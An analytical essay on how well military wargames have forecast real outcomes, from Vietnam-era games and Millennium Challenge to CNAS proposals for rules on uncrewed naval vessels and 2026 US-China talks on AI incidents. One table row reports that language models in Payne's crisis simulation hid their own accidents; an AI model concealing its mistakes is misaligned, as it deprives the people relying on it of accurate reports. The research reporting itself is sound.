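The policy under discussion was graduated pressure. The United States would bomb North Vietnam a little to signal that worse would follow unless the North stopped supporting the insurgency in the South. The games were therefore partly about how the other side would interpret that signal.

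*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the outcome hardly changed when the organisers changed the scenario, rules and players. In the games, bombing did not make North Vietnam give in, and the United States ended up in a long and costly war. After the 1962 game, the Red team explained that "our objective was to win even though it might take years", and that it thought Blue was merely trying not to lose.

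By that account, Red had understood the threat and decided to accept the consequences, so a clearer signal would have made no difference. Sustained American bombing began in March 1965, and Hanoi responded by sending more troops south, as Red had done. Red's move meets the first two tests of a prediction, because the players recorded it beforehand and it could have turned out wrong.

The game looks less impressive beside other methods, because it supported what careful analysts already believed. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, led a 1964 study of the same policy that included a game. The Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) reports that his committee doubted from the start that bombing would work, and that the wider study also warned of opposition at home. RAND researchers who conducted about 145 interviews, mostly with captured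 insurgents and defectors, also concluded that the enemy would be very hard to break.

It may not even have been independent of their work. In *To War or Not to War* (2024), a Hoover Institution panel discussion, Jacquelyn Schneider said that several Red players had commissioned the RAND research or been among its audience. But the timing is unclear, because another panellist, Mai Elliott, placed the Pentagon briefing after the Gulf of Tonkin resolution of August 1964, too late for the April game.

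The Hoover Institution has said that the games "accurately predicted the dates" on which the bombing would begin and US Marines would land at Da Nang. In the game the Marines landed on 26 February 1965, ten days before the actual landing on 8 March. That is close, but some of the players were helping to plan American policy, so the date may reflect existing plans more than foresight.

The organisers also wrote injects, which are events the players must respond to. In one, dated July 1964, the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh flies to New York in peasant dress and addresses the United Nations in fluent English. This never happened, but nobody counts it as a failed forecast because the players didn't come up with it. The same standard should apply to the Da Nang landing. Before calling its date a prediction, a historian would need to know whether the players arrived at it or the organisers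 wrote it into the scenario.

Mark Moyar, a historian on the panel, objected that the games mostly tested graduated pressure, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a much heavier attack from the beginning. The games therefore did not refute the Chiefs' proposal. Moyar also pointed to 1972, when North Vietnam agreed to a peace after intense bombing. That agreement does not show that the proposal would have worked in 1965, because the 1972 bombing had a much smaller aim. By then the United States had withdrawn most of its troops and was prepared to let North Vietnamese forces stay in the South.

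Some officials took the results seriously. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked his superior, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. Critics of the game's design, including General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, complained that the game gave too little weight to air power. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought it put emotion ahead of rational calculations of damage.

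Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Lyndon Johnson. Robert Johnson believed the president probably did read the findings of his study. Accepting those findings might not have changed the president's decision. Moyar argued that Lyndon Johnson expected a long and bloody war but thought leaving would be worse. Robert Johnson's committee could not suggest any other strategy that would have prevented a communist victory.

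The games may also have helped leaders put off a decision. William Bundy, a senior official, later described the planning in the spring of 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act. The 1965 game came too late to inform the decision to send more troops. It began on 26 July, two days before the president announced the increase. Organisers had scheduled several hours to brief senior officials on the result, but the officials gave them 30 minutes.

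### Millennium Challenge 2002

The US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, which combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres by thousands of troops. It was set in 2007, in a war against a country in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing Red force.

Micah Zenko's 2015 history of the exercise, published in War on the Rocks, describes how Red won the opening battle. The American side sent Van Riper an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. He concluded that an attack was coming whatever he replied, so he struck first with cruise missiles and small boats. He passed orders by motorcycle courier and light signals, which the Americans could not intercept electronically. In a few minutes of simulated fighting, the American fleet lost an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships.

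The ultimatum is the most relevant part for a study of signals. The American side meant it to force a choice, but Van Riper took it as notice of an attack, and he may well have been right. A threat that leaves the receiver no acceptable way to comply gives him a reason to fire first, even if he understands it.

The organisers then refloated the ships and continued, because thousands of real troops were waiting to rehearse landings and would otherwise have gone home. But they also restricted what Red could do, and Van Riper gave up his command in protest. Joint Forces Command later conceded in its report that these limits had in effect scripted the ending. The second half was still useful as training, but it could not show that the command's new methods of fighting would defeat an opponent free to choose its own tactics.

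The exercise showed only that such an attack could destroy an American fleet under the simulation's assumptions about missiles, defences and the position of the ships. People now cite the sinkings as a prediction that a similar attack would destroy a real fleet. From late 2023, the Houthi movement in Yemen fired missiles and drones at US warships for many months without sinking one. This isn't a fair test of that prediction, because the crews were on alert and seldom faced anything like Van Riper's single massed attack.

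An older wargame shows how easily an overturned ruling can be mistaken for a correct prediction. In May 1942, Japanese officers gamed their coming attack on Midway, and an umpire ruled that American bombers had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki cut the hits to three, which left only one carrier sunk, and that carrier was later returned to play. The next month, Japan lost four carriers at Midway. But the bombers in the game came from the island, whose aircraft did not hit a single carrier in the real battle. Dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. Ugaki therefore had some reason to doubt the nine hits, even though the American carriers put his fleet in great danger.

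### Role-playing against other methods of forecasting

Famous cases cannot show whether games usually forecast better than other methods. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong have tested this more directly. They described real conflicts to people and asked them to choose the outcome from a short list.

In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), Green compared three methods on six conflicts.

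| Method | Number of forecasts | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Participants played the parties and interacted | 158 | 64% |
| Game theorists made a forecast | 99 | 37% |
| Participants used unaided judgment | 207 | 28% |

Unaided judgment did about as well as picking an answer at random. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong tested whether people could get the benefit of role-playing just by imagining themselves in each party's position. Two groups of students tried this on nine conflicts. Those at the US Naval Postgraduate School were right 31 per cent of the time, and the others 33 per cent. Groups that acted out the roles against each other were right 60 per cent of the time.

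If this holds for military crises, having a live opponent matters more than having expert players. That would be a problem for games with a scripted rival, such as the Hoover Institution's Taiwan Strait game and the CSIS game, because their players had to imagine the other side, a method that barely beat guessing.

The evidence is thin, though. The 158 role-playing forecasts concern only six conflicts, so if the success rate in one conflict fell by 60 percentage points, the average would fall by 10. Most of the conflicts were disputes over matters such as pay or business, and none required anyone to interpret a machine. The participants also chose from outcomes that the researchers had written, whereas players in a crisis game have to think of the possible outcomes themselves.

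### Losing a drone, in games and in reality

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg gave national security professionals different versions of a crisis in which one side shot down the other's aircraft, either a drone or one with a crew. Players who lost a drone responded with more restraint. He called this "remote-controlled restraint" and checked it with a survey experiment and historical cases. This finding has come closer to a real test than any other about uncrewed systems.

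He had described his early results in War on the Rocks in January 2019, before Iran shot down a large US Navy surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz that June. President Donald Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off, saying they might kill 150 people, which would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He also said it would have made a big difference if the aircraft had carried a pilot. Iran claimed it had chosen not to shoot down a crewed American aircraft flying nearby.

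This fits the forecast unusually well, because the president's stated reason matches the one in the theory. But one incident isn't enough to establish how he would have responded if the aircraft had been crewed. The nearest comparison came six months later, when a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia, bombed five of its sites and, after protesters attacked the US embassy in Baghdad, killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The same president responded much more strongly to the same rival after an American was killed, but the embassy attack and other events also influenced that decision.

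The Black Sea collision of March 2023 is weaker evidence for restraint, because it is less clear that Russia meant to destroy the drone. A Russian fighter dumped fuel on the American drone and flew in front of it before hitting it. The United States protested but did not retaliate with force. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched, but the Pentagon released video of the encounter from the drone's camera. Such recordings are an advantage of uncrewed aircraft when people later try to work out what happened.

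War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* points out that the Russian fighter's behaviour would have violated a US-Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the US drone had carried a crew. The lack of a crew may therefore have reduced the pressure on Washington to retaliate and made the Russian pilot more willing to risk harassing the drone. Lin-Greenberg's games began after the aircraft was lost, so they could measure only the effect on retaliation. A game that let the other side decide whether to harass the aircraft could measure both effects.

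Remote pilots were flying the drones in these incidents, so the cases provide evidence about aircraft with no one on board, but very little about how a government would respond to an aircraft that chose its own actions.

### What the fighting of 2025 and 2026 can establish

India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Over the next three days both countries sent large numbers of drones across the border and shot down many of them. The fighting nevertheless grew to include missile strikes on air bases before a ceasefire on 10 May.

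The conflict does not show that drone losses caused the escalation or that they failed to limit it, because Pakistan had already shot down crewed Indian aircraft on the first night and both governments were under pressure to respond to deaths on the ground. Public accounts do not establish that an automated system misread a signal. To show that, an investigator would need to know what a drone's operator intended, how the other side's air-defence software labelled the drone, and what that side's commanders then believed. The two governments still dispute more basic facts, including how many aircraft each side lost.

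American forces used AI more openly in the 2026 campaign against Iran. The Maven system reportedly sped up the flow of information to senior commanders, but wrong reports can arrive as quickly as correct ones. If a strike hits the wrong building, knowing that the force used Maven is not enough to tell whether the mistake came from an old map, a poor informant, a commander's decision or the software.

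Open war is also a poor test of most of the games, because the misreadings of most interest happen earlier, while both governments still hope to avoid a fight. Once a commander has orders to destroy a target, he isn't trying to work out whether the other side wants to reassure him.

### AI findings that no crisis has tested

Several of the most discussed wargame results don't match any publicly recorded event. Some resemble one but differ in an important way.

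| Finding from a game or simulation | Closest real event | Why it is not a test |
|---|---|---|
| Players made weapons more autonomous to show resolve (RAND) | None publicly known | A rival could not easily see such a change |
| The speed of machines led to inadvertent escalation (RAND) | The Patriot accidents of 2003 | The missiles hit friendly aircraft, so no rival had to respond |
| Players who knew less about a rival's AI chose stronger attacks (CSIS) | None publicly known | It would take two similar crises that differed in what leaders knew |
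| After an AI weapon misfired, the rival's aims influenced players more than the weapon's reliability did (Hoover) | India's accidental launch of a missile into Pakistan in 2022 | No AI was involved, and the two countries were not in a crisis |
| Language models hid their accidents, and their rivals blamed the sender's character (Payne) | None publicly known | No government is known to have let a model run a crisis |

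After the 2022 launch, Pakistan announced that a missile had landed on its territory, and India admitted the next day that it had fired the missile by accident. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. No model in Payne's simulation tried to explain an accident and keep the peace. The comparison is limited, though, because the missile carried no live warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan had not been expecting an attack.

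Organisers can prepare now for a better test by publishing dated forecasts and the rules for scoring them. After a game about the frigate, for example, they might forecast that the other side will first report a deliberate manoeuvre in at least three of the next ten real encounters in which an uncrewed vessel loses its link. They could also ask naval officers who had not seen the game to forecast the same ten encounters. The main difficulty would be getting both navies to say what the vessel was doing and what the captain thought.

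## How do results become recommendations, and which have been adopted?

Suppose an uncrewed vessel turns when it loses its control link, and captains in a game often mistake the turn for an attack. The two navies could change the vessel, the frigate's display, the captains' training or the rules both sides follow, but that game does not show which change would prevent the mistake.

### From a misreading to a repair

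Analysts can use the signal log to narrow down which change to recommend. If the frigate's software displayed "attack manoeuvre" and the captain believed it, the navy should start with the software. If the screen showed only a change of heading and she inferred the hostile motive herself, a better classifier would make no difference.

| What changes | Possible repair | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
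| The machine | The vessel slows down and stops when it loses its link, instead of turning sharply | A stationary vessel is easy to capture |
| The display | The frigate's screen marks a contact as "possible lost link" | Crews may relax when an attacker copies the pattern |
| Training | Captains practise with recordings of failed links | Captains may learn to excuse real attacks |
| Rules between states | Both navies adopt a light or radio message that means "lost link" | The rival has to cooperate, and either side can send the signal falsely |

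Uncrewed vehicles can be captured. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider from the sea off the Philippines while its mother ship was trying to recover it. China gave it back five days later.

Each navy can make only some of the fixes. The vessel's owner can change how the vessel behaves, but only the frigate's navy can change the frigate's display. Organisers who advise one government may have to recommend the second-best fix because only the other side can make the best one.

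The organisers then replay the game with the repair and keep everything else the same. Suppose captains misread 10 of 20 lost links without a warning lamp and 4 of 20 with one. That is encouraging, but a gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the lamp made no difference. The replay also has to include real attacks, in case the lamp makes captains miss more of them.

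A game cannot show whether the lamp would work at sea, because the umpire just announces that it is lit. A live trial would show whether sailors can see it from two miles away in rain. It might reveal that the electrical fault that cuts the data link also cuts power to the lamp.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) studied AI in the systems that governments use to command nuclear forces. It concludes that its interviews, panel discussions and tabletop exercise "validated many well-established risks", but agreement among experts shows only that they share a worry. Its most pronounced finding was that participants discounted information from AI tools, which suggests changing the tools' display or users' training. The confidence-building measures named in its subtitle work between states, so they would not correct an adviser's distrust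 of his own software.

A report is more useful when it says which of its lessons are ready to use. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick (2023), in a written statement about a Taiwan exercise to a US House committee, urged Congress to act on several lessons that year. They said economic warfare and a long war with China needed more research before anyone wrote legislation.

### CNAS's rules for uncrewed systems

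CNAS's study of uncrewed systems followed a different order. Its author, Tom Shugart, looked for gaps in the existing rules and drafted measures to fill them before experts played the South China Sea crisis. Participants read his draft in advance, according to *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* by Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the work. They then split into groups and imagined how the crisis would unfold under different sets of measures.

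This is a reasonable way to improve a draft. But the exercise began with a legal gap rather than an observed misreading, and participants predicted how each measure would work instead of demonstrating its effect through their own mistakes. Founders Pledge reports that one participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before, so there was little earlier evidence to draw on.

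Shugart built on rules that navies already know. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, tell vessels when to give way and which lights to show. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, the American and Soviet navies promised not to aim guns or missile launchers at each other's passing ships in mock attacks. The voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies adopted in 2014, adds standard radio phrases and advises commanders not to point fire-control radars at ships they meet. In two memoranda from 2014 and 2015, the United States and China applied similar rules to their ships and aircraft.

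Most of these rules assume a crew. According to Founders Pledge, the 2014 memorandum takes its definition of a military vessel partly from Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires a warship to have a crew under military discipline. So a frigate captain who points her targeting radar at a patrol boat is ignoring the code's advice if the boat is crewed, but may not be if it is uncrewed.

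In War on the Rocks, Shugart also notes that the 2014 memorandum lists shining a laser at personnel among the acts commanders should avoid, but does not cover blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming its control channel. Either act could make the vessel behave strangely, and the captain who caused the behaviour might then treat it as a threat.

CNAS recommends that both sides avoid such interference. It also proposes radio frequencies for crewed ships to communicate with uncrewed ones, standard signals, and a way to show that a platform is out of control. In a crisis, either side could announce areas where its uncrewed systems would operate unarmed.

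The COLREGs already have a signal that comes close to "out of control". A vessel "not under command" shows two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day, to signal that it cannot manoeuvre as the rules require and others must keep clear. An uncrewed vessel that has lost the link to its operator may still steer normally. If it showed the two red lights and then turned, another ship's captain would have good reason to suspect a trick, so a lost link needs its own signal.

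### What a rival can check

Because the United States and China trust each other so little, CNAS advises basing the measures on things the other side can observe.

| A rival can usually check | A rival cannot readily check |
|---|---|
| Where a system is and how it moves | Whether a person or software is controlling it |
| Its lights and markings, and sometimes its weapons | When its program allows it to fire |
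| Whether it follows agreed rules in routine encounters | How its owner will react if someone destroys it |
| Whether its broadcast position matches other sensors | Whether it carries nuclear weapons |

A lost-link lamp belongs partly in each column because the captain can see that it is lit but not whether the link has failed. An attacker could switch the lamp on to get closer.

How useful the lamp is then depends on how common attacks are. In a hypothetical set of 100 sharp turns by uncrewed vessels, each turn is caused by either a lost link or preparation for an attack. Every vessel with a lost link shows the lamp, and so do half of those preparing to attack.

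| | Lost links | Attack preparations | Lamps lit by attackers | Chance that a lit lamp hides an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 95 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 ÷ 97.5 = 2.6% |
| Crisis | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% |

These invented numbers show how a good signal can fail in a crisis even if nobody withdraws from the agreement. The attackers cheat at the same rate in both rows. In normal times the captain can sensibly relax when she sees the lamp, but in a crisis she would be wrong to relax one time in four.

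Navies could make the lost-link signal harder to fake, for example by requiring a vessel that sends it to slow to five knots and turn away from the nearest ship, which an attacker would be reluctant to do. That ship's captain could check both movements on her own radar.

The study recommends that both countries agree never to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines. This would be the only measure that neither side could suspend. The recommendation does not fit the study's own advice, because the study also lists the presence of nuclear weapons among the things that a rival can't readily check. The ban might still be worthwhile, because a public promise gives officials a reason to resist a future proposal to break it, but it would do less to reassure a rival who suspected that the promise was false.

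A rival can also provoke an uncrewed vessel to study how it is programmed, which CNAS refers to as "stimulative intelligence". A frigate that cuts across the vessel's bow may be collecting information rather than preparing to attack, and the vessel's owner will find it hard to tell which. Publishing the vessel's rules of behaviour would remove some of the reason to provoke it.

China may object to the emphasis on verification. According to CNAS, Chinese experts tend to see inspection as an advantage for the stronger side, and China usually wants trust to come before verification. Western governments more often hope that verification will create trust. Measures that a ship's captain can check by sight may avoid part of this dispute, since no inspector has to come aboard.

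### Should one side go first?

CNAS recommends that the United States first make its own declaration, in coordination with allies that have signed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The United States would then seek small changes to the US-Chinese agreements, and only after that a more comprehensive deal. Shugart told Breaking Defense that a declaration would let the United States set the terms of the debate and pressure Beijing. He had also argued that the United States would give up little and that predictable American vessels would not add to the confusion.

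The last of these arguments is strongest where the danger is collision. Breaking Defense illustrates it with a careful driver among reckless ones, who is less likely to crash even if the others do not change. A vessel that gives way as the COLREGs require will hit fewer ships, whatever the other navy thinks of it.

A signal works only if the receiver knows what it means and believes it. An American lost-link lamp will not help a Chinese captain who has never heard of it or who thinks it is a trick. The declaration would not help American captains interpret Chinese vessels either. It is meant to put pressure on Beijing, but Shugart concedes in War on the Rocks that an American-led declaration might make China more suspicious.

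A replay could separate these effects. In some groups both navies would use the lamp, in others only the American navy would, and in the rest neither would. Half the Chinese captains in the American-only groups would receive a briefing on the lamp. If only the briefed captains interpreted it correctly, a speech in Washington would not be enough, and the United States would need to explain the signal to the Chinese navy repeatedly.

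Older agreements suggest that such rules can reduce dangerous encounters without ending them. CNAS credits the 1972 agreement with fewer and less serious collisions between the American and Soviet navies, although Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their border. Their troops still fought there in 2020, but with fists and clubs rather than firearms, so the agreements may have saved lives.

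### The right to suspend the rules

CNAS warns that either side might set the measures aside in a full crisis. Shugart writes in War on the Rocks that the scenario exercises pointed to this weakness.

The warning is easy to miss because it appears near the end of the study and not in the executive summary. According to a footnote, a large language model generated the summary and people lightly edited it. The editors may have chosen to leave the warning out, since the press release does not mention it either. Either way, a minister who read only the summary would learn that acting alone could be beneficial, but not that the measures might fail in the crisis they were meant for.

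CNAS's proposal would let either country exempt its uncrewed systems from every measure except the nuclear one, at any time and for as long as it needed. This makes the agreement easier to sign, because neither military would have to accept those restrictions permanently. But announcing an exemption would also send a signal. If the United States suspended the rules during a crisis to protect its drones from jamming, China might conclude that an attack was coming.

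Negotiators could reduce that risk by requiring 24 hours' notice and a stated reason, or by allowing exemptions for individual measures. With an exemption, a navy might stop broadcasting its vessels' positions but keep the lost-link signal. Organisers could test the exemptions by having the American side suspend every measure in some plays and only the broadcasts in others, and recording how likely the Chinese side thinks an attack is.

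### Testing a system for escalation

RAND drew more modest advice from its 2020 game. It told governments to assess the escalation risk of new systems and new ways of using them, to develop deterrence theory that takes machines into account, and to wargame more scenarios. Asking for more tests was sensible because the evidence came from one game, but the advice includes nothing specific that a navy could install or negotiate.

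Such an assessment could catch problems that the Pentagon's required tests miss, because a vessel that works exactly as designed may still alarm a foreign captain. RAND's distinction between systems and ways of using them is also useful, because a test of a single vessel would not reveal problems that arise when many are used together. For example, one vessel that heads for a preset meeting point after losing its link may worry nobody, but if fifty vessels lost their links to the same jammer, they would all head for that point at once, which could look like the start of a massed attack.

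A navy would also need a pass mark. It could put the new vessel and the crewed boat it replaces through the same encounters, with officers from outside the project playing the foreign captains. If the captains reported attacks more often when facing the new vessel, the navy would have to change the vessel's behaviour or limit where it operates.

### An agreement on incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre make the broader case for such measures in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They point out that a human officer can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous system follows its program even when its commander would not want the result. Commanders cannot foresee every situation, so sending such a system into a crisis commits them in advance to actions they may later regret.

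Horowitz and Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, inspired by the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. The later CNAS study took up the idea. Founders Pledge says it gave CNAS $100,000 to explore whether the agreement was feasible and advised another fund to give the same amount.

The 1972 agreement worked through captains, who could remember the rules, radio each other and complain afterwards. The two navies met every year to review incidents. With autonomous vessels, much of the work of preventing incidents would have to happen earlier, when programmers decide what a vessel does if a frigate crosses its bow. A mistake in the code could affect every vessel that runs it, so an annual meeting might be too slow. But once both sides have identified the fault, an update could correct the whole fleet much faster than a navy could retrain its captains.

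Evidence would be the harder problem, because a navy explaining an incident might have to hand over the vessel's log, which would show its rival how the vessel makes decisions. A short report with agreed contents, such as the time the link failed and whether a person had ordered the turn, would reveal less, but the rival would have to take most of it on trust.

Horowitz and Scharre do not expect confidence-building measures to solve every problem. They note that governments around 1900 sometimes foresaw the danger of a new weapon but wrote rules that did not suit the form it eventually took. This favours agreements that navies can revise easily, though these may also be easy to weaken.

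### What governments have adopted

Governments have so far agreed more readily on principles than on detailed rules for encounters. The Pentagon's directive, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Belfer Center praises the Pentagon for publishing its policy when other countries keep theirs secret. Publication helps foreign governments understand American intentions but does not reveal which setting a particular vessel is using. The White House has since ordered a review of the directive.

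In February 2023 the United States also launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which is not legally binding. Breaking Defense reports that the State Department and the Pentagon condensed the Pentagon's policies into principles for other countries, and that representatives of more than 50 countries met in March 2024 to discuss how to apply them.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made that commitment on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. This sequence matches CNAS's advice to declare first and negotiate later, although it does not prove that the declaration persuaded China. The commitment itself differs from what CNAS advised, because neither government can easily check how the other would make a launch decision. The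 statement also does not cover warning software, which could mislead a leader who keeps full control of the final order.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Five days later, after a summit between President Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The announcement called AI "super intelligence" or SI, Trump's preferred term. The next exchange was due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

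Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect the channel to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or an accidental cyberattack on a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to notify each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command systems.

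A warning sent through such a channel would probably reach the frigate's captain too late. News of a lost link would have to pass from the operator to his navy, Washington, Beijing and then the ship, and each stage could delay or distort it. The channel might still stop a government from retaliating the next morning. But China has a record of closing military contacts when relations deteriorate, as it did after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. CNAS says Beijing appears to treat such contacts as a reward for better American behaviour, so the channel may be shut when it is most useful.

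In early November, Bessent said that the dialogue had been established and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). As of 17 November, the talks planned for that month had not begun, and public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

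Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions" made by SI, and not to let it carry out "major military actions" on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a more general version from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

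Bessent's phrase "any military decisions" sets a stricter limit than "major military actions". An air-defence system that fires on its own at an incoming missile may break the first limit but not the second. The Pentagon's directive permits some weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, so the stricter phrase might conflict with American policy.

A short tabletop exercise could show how much the United States and China disagree. Organisers would give officers from both countries the same 20 cases, such as an automatic warning shot or a drone that returns fire after losing its communications link, and ask which the understanding forbids. If the two groups answered a case differently, one side could accuse the other of bad faith when it came up in a crisis. Negotiators could then settle those cases in writing.

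### The slower work on international rules

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous ships. In early 2024 CNAS expected voluntary guidance in 2025 and mandatory rules in 2028. In June 2025 the agency's safety committee moved those dates to May 2026 and January 2032. Even the mandatory code would not cover warships, because it is for cargo ships and builds on a shipping convention that exempts warships. The COLREGs apply to warships on the high seas, so changing them would do more for naval encounters. Shugart lists lights, sound signals, distress signals and the responsibility of remote operators among the parts that need amending.

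UN experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years under a procedure that requires consensus. In December 2024, the General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, but it called for consultations and did not ban the weapons. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres was still saying in November 2026 that states must prohibit them. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover an unarmed vessel like the one that shadows the frigate.

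The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have produced voluntary statements. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. These statements could help governments use the same terms, but they do not specify details such as which light an uncrewed vessel should show.

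### Which decisions can be traced to a wargame?

The CNAS exercise took place in September 2023, after the directive and the political declaration had come out, so it cannot have shaped either. The RAND game came before the declaration and the directive's 2023 update, but that does not show that anyone in government used its results. Human control of nuclear weapons also had other advocates, including a US national commission on AI, which in 2021 advised Washington to seek that commitment from China and Russia.

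The clearest example of a wargame influencing a decision is the Naval War College's 1933 game, after which the navy dropped its plan for a direct advance to the Philippines. More recently, the Marine Corps decided in 2020 to give up its tanks, under a plan whose published report cites wargames among its sources. Paul Van Riper, the Red commander in Millennium Challenge, was one of the retired officers who opposed the plan. Both decisions concerned how to fight a war rather than how to avoid misunderstandings.

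Lawmakers can also take part in wargames. Members of the House committee that received the statement from Pettyjohn and colleagues had played the Taiwan exercise in April 2023, and the next month the committee adopted ten recommendations on Taiwan that drew on it. The exercise probably increased support for the proposals, but several, such as faster arms deliveries, already had backing in Congress.

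The evidence is weaker for the CNAS measures. Founders Pledge says current and former senior officials attended the workshop, and suggests that this means many of the relevant decision-makers were already involved. It also acknowledges that the ideas matter only if governments implement them. Officials attend many workshops, and those at this one may have agreed with the proposals beforehand. A draft of the American position from before September 2023, and a later draft with changes the exercise had suggested, would be much better evidence than attendance.
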